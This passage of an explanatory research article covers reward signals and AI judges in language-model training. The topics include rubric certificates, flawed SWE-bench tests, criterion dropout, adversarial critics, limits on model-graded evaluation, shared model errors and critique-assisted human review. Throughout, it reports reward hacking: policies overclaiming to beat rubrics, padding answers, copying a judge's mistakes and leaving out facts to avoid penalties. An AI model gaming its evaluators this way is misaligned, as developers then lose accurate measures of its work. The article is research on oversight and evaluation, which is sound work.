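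Detailed criteria may even make a rubric easier to exploit. The researchers also tried a single crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. It was exploited on 64% of the 45 questions, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were exploited at least as often. One possible reason is that anyone trying to exploit a specific criterion can see from it which claim to make. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the researchers had picked the questions because rubrics from some of the same models failed on them.

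The rubrics that no answer exploited came from certificates, which are prepared statements of what the evidence does and doesn't support. A certificate explains why the question has no supported answer, lists the claims that an honest answer must and must not make, and describes tricks to watch for, such as piling up citations. Anyone with a certificate could write an honest answer in a few minutes. Qin and colleagues checked the certificates with an automatic audit that worked out again, from the question and documents alone, why there was no answer. One of the researchers then inspected and revised all 169 certificates in the full benchmark by hand.

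For these questions, writing the certificate amounts to solving the task, because the task is to recognise what the evidence permits. Certificates can still be useful for training. A developer could write several thousand and hope that the policy learns to admit when evidence is missing, including on questions that have no certificate. Reference answers in mathematics work the same way. But because somebody has to work out the answer to write each certificate, the perfect result is no evidence that a rubric can be reliable without that work.

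Even the certificates were incomplete at first. One concerned whether vitamin D reduces mortality, which the documents left open. It prohibited overclaiming in only one direction, so a flat "No, it does not reduce mortality" passed as honest. The researchers noticed the gap when such an answer got through, and rewrote the certificate to prohibit overclaiming in both directions.

Deciding whether an answer violates a certificate is also hard, so the failure rate that Qin and colleagues measured depended heavily on which model judged violations. Claude Opus 5 found the fewest violations, 15 in 45 answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-sol each found the same 15 and at least 15 more. However, all three models had read the same certificates, so a mistake in a certificate could have misled all of them. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers. Qin and colleagues checked these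 and found that two omitted something their certificates required and the third attributed a figure to the wrong source.

The true failure rate is therefore uncertain. It is also unclear how often ordinary training would run into these failures, because the answers came from a model that had read the rubric and was trying to beat it. In a smaller test, a model that hadn't seen the rubric answered 18 of the questions five times each, and the rubric was used only to choose the best answer to each question. For 13 questions, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the chosen answer was honest every time. For the other five, the model never gave an honest answer, so no evaluator could have picked one. Choosing among five ordinary answers is a far weaker search than reinforcement learning, so this test doesn't show what a policy would find over thousands of steps.

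### Tests that reject correct programs

A program that runs tests doesn't use judgement, so any mistake in its results comes from the tests. In the earlier experiments with HumanEval, wrong programs passed because there were too few tests. Tests can also fail correct programs by requiring things that don't matter.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system reads the report and edits the code, and tests then check whether the problem is fixed. People reviewed the tasks to remove faulty ones before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them.

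In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, accepting only one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, since OpenAI looked at tasks that models tended to fail, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

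In GRPO, tests that reject every program in a group, including correct ones, only waste computation. But if one program happens to pass, training can reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose the tests call a function by a name that the task description never gives. A policy is most likely to use that name if it has seen the project's own solution, so training would reward remembering the solution over solving the problem. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had already seen some of the material in training.

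OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement set of tasks. It later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Running tests takes little computation and no skill, so by those measures the evaluator is still much simpler than the programmer it grades. But writing tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one has proved difficult, even for people trying to fix the faults of an earlier set.

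Rubrics can have the same flaw. A response about nursemaid's elbow that explains loose ligaments in plain words would fail a criterion that requires the phrase "ligament laxity", though a parent might understand it better. Tests and rubrics can both leave out things that matter and require things that don't. In each case, people found the faults by looking at what models produced. This supports the Qwen team's argument in *The Verification Horizon* that people often can't state everything they want in advance.

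### Dropping criteria at random

If complete criteria are out of reach, a developer can still try to limit how far a policy exploits the ones it has. Yang and colleagues do this by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. With weights $w_k$ and the judge's verdicts $g_k$ as before, and all weights positive, the reward becomes

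$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All 16 responses to a prompt share the same selection, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. It is meant to stop a simple trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organised", from earning a reward every time.

They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much per token, scored their answers on two other sets of prompts with their own criteria: HealthBench-Hard, which contains difficult medical prompts, and ResearchQA, which contains questions about research. The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, late enough for reward hacking to have set in.

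| Test and policy size | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are less convincing than they look. The largest, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated it, the policy scored 23.1, slightly below the one trained on all criteria. The gains on ResearchQA are probably real, because they are mostly larger and appear at every policy size.

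Dropout mainly slows the decline in score after its peak. For the largest policy on ResearchQA, the peak score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout would therefore help only a little if a developer knew when to stop training, and would still leave a large decline if they didn't.

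Dropping more than half of the criteria seems to remove too much. With about 60% dropped, the largest policy's medical score was 27.7, slightly worse than with all the criteria. A method that gave extra weight to the criteria on which the current responses differed most scored even lower, at 27.0.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately at the same rate.

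None of this gives the policy a signal about faults the rubric leaves out. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response's advantage under dropout is, on average, its ordinary advantage multiplied by the share of criteria kept. The method therefore rewards the same things as before but adds noise, which is largest when a response's lead depends on a single criterion. The stronger judge also graded with written criteria, so its scores wouldn't show whether answers had become padded or less accurate in ways those criteria ignore.

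Some signs suggest that dropout reduces padding anyway. Late in the science run without dropout, every response from the largest policy reached the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Responses from policies trained with dropout stayed more varied. Comparing responses with and without dropout without using a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether dropout made the answers better.

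### Adding criteria as faults appear

A developer can also revise the rubrics during training. Mahmoud and colleagues point to two projects that do this. Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria by comparing pairs of responses, and DR Tulu trains a research assistant with rubrics that evolve. The argument for both is that developers writing a rubric before training can't anticipate faults that appear only as the policy changes.

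This addresses the missing criteria, provided that something notices the fault. The experiment with and without rubrics gives some reason for optimism, because three strong models noticed padding and false claims once they were free to look for them. They could presumably have written criteria against both, much as Viswanathan and colleagues corrected their checklists by hand. But a strong model that reads the policy's outputs throughout training is an extra evaluator, so training no longer relies only on the rubric and its simpler judge.

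In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to listing criteria at all. They argue that for tasks such as writing a program, the possible test cases are endless. Even where a full list exists, they argue, checking every item on every response takes too much work, and nobody knows how to weigh the items against each other. They avoid the weights by counting a response as correct only if it meets every criterion. If $R(x, y, c)$ is 1 when response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, then a response is correct when the lowest of these values across all criteria is 1. Finding one failed criterion is therefore enough to show that a response is wrong.

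A second language model, the critic, does the searching. It reads the response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a doubtful date or an input that would crash the program. An outside validator then checks that single point. If the fault is real, the critic earns a reward and the policy doesn't. If not, the policy earns it. Training therefore aims at

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

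where the policy supplies $y$ and the critic supplies $c$. This puts into practice Christiano's suggestion that one AI system should look for flaws in another's work.

In one test, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies, and a validator checked claims against Wikipedia. Before training, 65.3% of the model's claims were correct. Training with the critic raised this to 88.9%, using about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks, and an ordinary reward model reached 72.3%. The critic and the policy started as copies of the same model, so finding one probable mistake doesn't seem to require a stronger model than writing the biography does.

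The critic has to keep learning too. When Wu and colleagues froze it in an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, 82.5% of claims were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic. But the policy achieved this partly by saying less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy with the learning critic gave 21.6. A score that only penalises errors encourages a policy to leave things out, whereas the medical rubrics encouraged padding because they mostly rewarded inclusion.

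In programming, the learning critic also did better, though by less. The share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the one trained with the learning critic solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems. Averaged over several programming benchmarks, the method scored 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the existing tests and 55.1 for no further training. It used 2,000 training problems, about a tenth as many as training on the existing tests used.

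The method still depends on a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. Wikipedia already contains the facts that a biography needs, so, as with answer keys, other people had done the difficult work of establishing what was correct. For medical advice, the validator would need a trustworthy source that covers the particular patient's case.

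A critic saves people from listing every instance of a fault, but they still have to choose the kinds of fault it looks for and find a way to confirm each kind. In the biographies, the critic only had to find the next false claim, so a biography could be dull, badly organised or silent about the most important event in a person's life without losing any reward.

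## Whether a model can grade another model as capable as itself

In the biography experiments, Wikipedia was used to determine which was right when the critic and the policy disagreed. Many tasks have no such source, and the best judge available may be a model about as capable as the policy, or even the policy itself. People can then label some of the responses and use those labels to correct the judge. How much work this saves depends on how many human labels the judge can replace.

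In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can replace at most half of the true labels needed for the evaluation. A developer who would need 1,000 true labels to measure a new model precisely enough still needs at least 500, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The theorem is about measuring a finished model, so it applies to training only indirectly.

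### Why the saving stops at half

Suppose a developer wants to know the share $s$ of a model's answers that are right. People have marked $n$ answers, and the judge has marked those and a much larger number $N$ of others. The judge's average alone could be badly wrong, for example if the judge is lenient. But the developer can estimate the judge's bias on the answers that people also marked, and subtract it. If $h_i$ is the human verdict on answer $i$ and $j_i$ is the judge's, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the corrected estimate is

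$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} j_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} (h_i - j_i)$$

This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. At best, the refined version reduces the number of labels needed to $1-\rho^2$ of the original number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method does better with pass-or-fail verdicts, unless it uses information about the individual questions.

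We still have to show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. A judge that accepted every answer would be correct whenever the model was, so its accuracy would equal the model's. A judge no more accurate than the model is therefore no more accurate than one that never reads the answers. It can still be informative if it makes a different kind of mistake, but only to a limited extent.

The limit is easiest to derive for a judge that gives each answer a probability $p$ of being right. Assume these probabilities are well calibrated, so that 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are right. The remaining uncertainty about an answer, measured as a variance, is $p(1-p)$, compared with $s(1-s)$ without a judge. The share of labels still needed is the average of the first divided by the second. If the judge turned each probability into a verdict by a random draw, it would be wrong with probability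 $2p(1-p)$. A judge no more accurate than the model is wrong at least $1-s$ of the time, so $p(1-p)$ must average at least $(1-s)/2$. Therefore

$$\text{share of labels still needed} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-s)/2}{s(1-s)} = \frac{1}{2s}$$

Since $s$ is at most 1, this share is at least one half. Dorner and colleagues show that the same limit holds for judges that only mark answers as pass or fail, provided the judges are right at least half the time.

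The saving approaches half only when both models are almost always right. If both are 80% accurate, the developer needs at least 625 of the 1,000 labels, and reaches that minimum only with an unusual judge that accepts 75% of right answers and no wrong ones. Other judges with the same accuracy save less. One that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones leaves the developer needing about 735 labels, and one that accepts every answer leaves the developer needing all 1,000.

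### Savings in practice and exceptions

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses. On MMLU, pass-or-fail judges never saved more than half of the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. GPT-4 saved no more than half even when judging the weaker Llama3-70B. The savings were often much smaller than half, especially on MMLU. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference rarely helped more than having 50% more labels, which would reduce the number needed from 1,000 to about 667.

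The judge can save more labels if it makes fewer errors than the model. With half as many errors, the lower limit falls from 500 labels to 250. This could happen because the judge is a stronger model, or because judging is easier than doing the task. The theorem shows what follows when checking is about as hard as producing, so it doesn't show that a simple evaluator must fail on a task like sorting, where checking the result is easier than producing it.

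High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful judge either. Llama3-70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key to rank the ten best models changed their order substantially. An artificial judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, kept the ranking almost intact. As in the analysis of GRPO, random mistakes did far less harm than systematic ones.

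A systematic pattern in a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets those 80 right and another 10. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge marks it as right. Model A therefore scores 90 and model B scores 80, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even after correcting the judge in cases like this, a developer would still need at least 889 of the 1,000 labels.

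### Correcting for known error rates

Another way to correct a judge is to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is $a = ts + f(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers, and we estimate from human labels that it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The corrected share of right answers is 71%. But if people labelled only 100 answers, about 29 of them are wrong, too few to estimate $f$ well. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for this example.

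| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no judge | ±8.9 points |
| Correction with error rates estimated from those labels | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference at its best | ±6.4 points |
| Correction with error rates known exactly | ±1.3 points |

With so few labels, the simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Almost all of the correction's uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's error rates.

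*Noisy but Valid* (2026), by Feng, Shen and colleagues, presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below some limit. The test requires a wider safety margin when the judge's error rates are uncertain, which keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level. They call the difference between the test with estimated error rates and the test with exact ones the "Oracle Gap". With 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, all the practical methods they compared did worse than a test using the exact error rates. Their method detects safe models more reliably than human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. It also detects them less reliably than versions of prediction-powered inference do, but they accept this because knowing both of the judge's error rates helps a developer choose a judge.

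In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce the uncertainty by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make likely. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also sorts responses by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came when labels were scarce. The method accepts a small bias in return for less random error, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only unbiased estimates, doesn't strictly apply to it. Still, a 30% reduction is only about what a developer would get from 40% more labels.

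### What carries over to training

Training doesn't require an accurate estimate of how often the policy is right. GRPO only needs better responses to score higher than worse ones, and a judge can sometimes score them that way without human labels. The theorem therefore sets no minimum number of labels for training a policy.

For the same reason, correcting the judge's average has no effect on GRPO. The correction subtracts $f$ from every score and divides the result by $t-f$, which leaves the advantages unchanged. To help training, a correction has to change some responses' scores relative to others, which requires knowing where the judge goes wrong as well as how often.

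In Rad and colleagues' simplest model of GRPO, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth equals the speed of learning as a fraction of the speed with a perfect judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the policy, and the policy is right at least half the time, that correlation is at most 0.71. Learning would then be at least 29% slower than with a perfect judge, but it could continue if the judge's errors were random.

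Systematic errors are more serious. In the yes-or-no example, a policy that copied all of the judge's answers would score 100 while getting only 70 questions right. A policy that starts with 90 right answers would get worse if trained against this judge. A judge that reads a policy's reasoning instead of comparing answers might accept a correct answer that differs from its own, so real judges won't always make a better policy worse.

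Developers also need to measure the policy during training to know whether its gains are real, and the theorem applies directly to these measurements. The judge's bias can differ between policies, and both 2026 methods assume that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same model, so a developer who corrects the judge at the start of a run may need new labels later. If ten checks each required 1,000 labels without a judge, a judge no more accurate than the policy couldn't reduce the total below 5,000.

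### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge's mistakes are likely to be systematic if they occur mainly on questions it can't answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each response against a correct answer. The researchers removed responses on which the analysts didn't reach a clear verdict, then compared the judges' verdicts with the analysts'.

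They split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it took the test. Each judge graded without a reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written or corrected by people. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts, where higher is better.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
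|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a human reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong. A correct reference brought agreement on these questions close to or above the level on the other questions, so although they may also be harder to grade for other reasons, that can't be the main explanation. The judges could apparently compare two answers well enough but didn't know which was right. A fourth judge, Yi 1.5 34B, did poorly on both kinds of question without a reference, so the pattern isn't universal.

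Overall agreement can hide a judge's weakness on questions it can't answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.48 across all questions, much closer to its result on the questions it could answer, because it could answer most of them. In training, the questions the judge can't answer matter disproportionately, since they are where the policy could learn something the judge doesn't know.

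Krumdick and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, given good human references, agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with references written by models. This is further evidence that a reference answer can substitute for ability in the judge, as it did in training with rubrics. But the reference has to be right, and 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

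Correct references take a lot of work. Each business and finance question took about an hour to create, including the answer. At that rate, a training set as large as the 12,519 prompts Mahmoud and colleagues used in medicine would take one expert roughly six years of working time.

Law may show the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the models' work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The disagreement may reflect a lack of legal knowledge, but it could also have other causes, such as a different standard for good legal writing.

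### Mistakes that models share

Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. An existing measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

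$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. A $\kappa$ of zero means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

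In one study, nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which a program could check, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

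Across all judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. This is partly because better models resemble good judges more and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and was generally weaker for larger judges.

A judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is grading would be more likely to accept a mistake that it makes itself. This would produce the same preference even if the judge had no bias toward related models as such. A policy could therefore earn reward by adopting the judge's mistakes, and if a third, similar model did the final check, the developer might not notice.

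Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this continues, developers will find it harder to assemble a panel of judges that don't share weaknesses. For now, combining different judges seems useful, because the three leading 2026 models tested on applying rubrics mostly made different mistakes.

Differences between models can also let a weaker model help train a stronger one. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained more when the two were less alike. They attribute this to the weaker model having some knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

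### Models that grade themselves

Self-grading has succeeded on some tasks, even though this reasoning implies that a model should be the worst possible judge of its own work. Two examples are Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and integration, which means finding a function whose derivative is a given expression. On both tasks, language models trained on their own grades, without reference solutions, improved about as much as they did when a formal check supplied the reward. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which had already been trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs, reached the qualifying standard for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Integration Bee competition.

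Both tasks are much easier to check than to do. To check a Countdown solution, the model works through one calculation and confirms that it uses only the given numbers. To check that the integral of $xe^x$ is $(x-1)e^x$, it takes the derivative, which follows fixed rules, and gets $xe^x$ back. The model can therefore be a more accurate judge than solver, and the assumption behind Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't hold. These results are good evidence that a language model can replace a checking program on such tasks, but weak evidence that it can grade medical advice, where a model that has forgotten a drug interaction can't recover it by working backwards from the answer.

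A model can also grade itself by majority vote, even when answers are not easy to check. It answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and answers that match it are rewarded. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on this reward improved both the model's reasoning and the quality of the votes, which led to further improvement. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest among many wrong ones, the most common answer will almost always be right with enough attempts, so the vote is far more accurate than a single answer. The judge has no knowledge that the policy lacks, but it uses more computation for each question.

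If the most common answer is wrong, however, rewarding the majority answer makes the model even more likely to give it. The reward also depends only on whether the model's answers agree, not on whether they are right, so a model could earn full marks by giving the same answer to every question.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

The main reply to these problems is to use the model to point out flaws and leave the final decision to a person, as Christiano suggested. The critic only has to find enough real flaws to make the person's work easier, even if it is no more accurate overall than the policy. The person can reject any flaws it invents.

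William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the experiments suggested that even these models had relevant knowledge that they didn't express. A model asked to list the flaws in a response may therefore leave out some that it could recognise.

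In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described each bug. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a critic to comment on code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

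But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and a convincing false alarm could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This supports keeping people involved, at least with the models of that time. The researchers could make the critic more thorough or more cautious, but greater thoroughness tended to bring more false alarms.

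False alarms take up a larger share of the reviewer's time as the policy improves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of faulty programs and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it flags 135, of which 40 are faulty. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 107, of which 8 are faulty. The reviewer still has about four-fifths as many programs to read, but the share of alarms that are false has risen from about 70% to about 93%.

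Even with a critic's help, people can't score every response in a training run, so newer methods also automate the confirmation, as Shao and colleagues did with their second model and Wu and colleagues did with their Wikipedia validator. The developer still needs a standard for deciding what counts as a real flaw.

Confirming the flaws a critic reports still doesn't reveal the ones it doesn't report, and a person who relies on the critic might search less carefully than they would alone. To estimate how many flaws get through, someone has to examine a sample of the responses the critic didn't flag. In the example with 10 faulty programs, the critic misses 2, which are among the 893 programs it didn't flag. A reviewer who examined 100 of those 893 at random would have about a 79% chance of finding neither.
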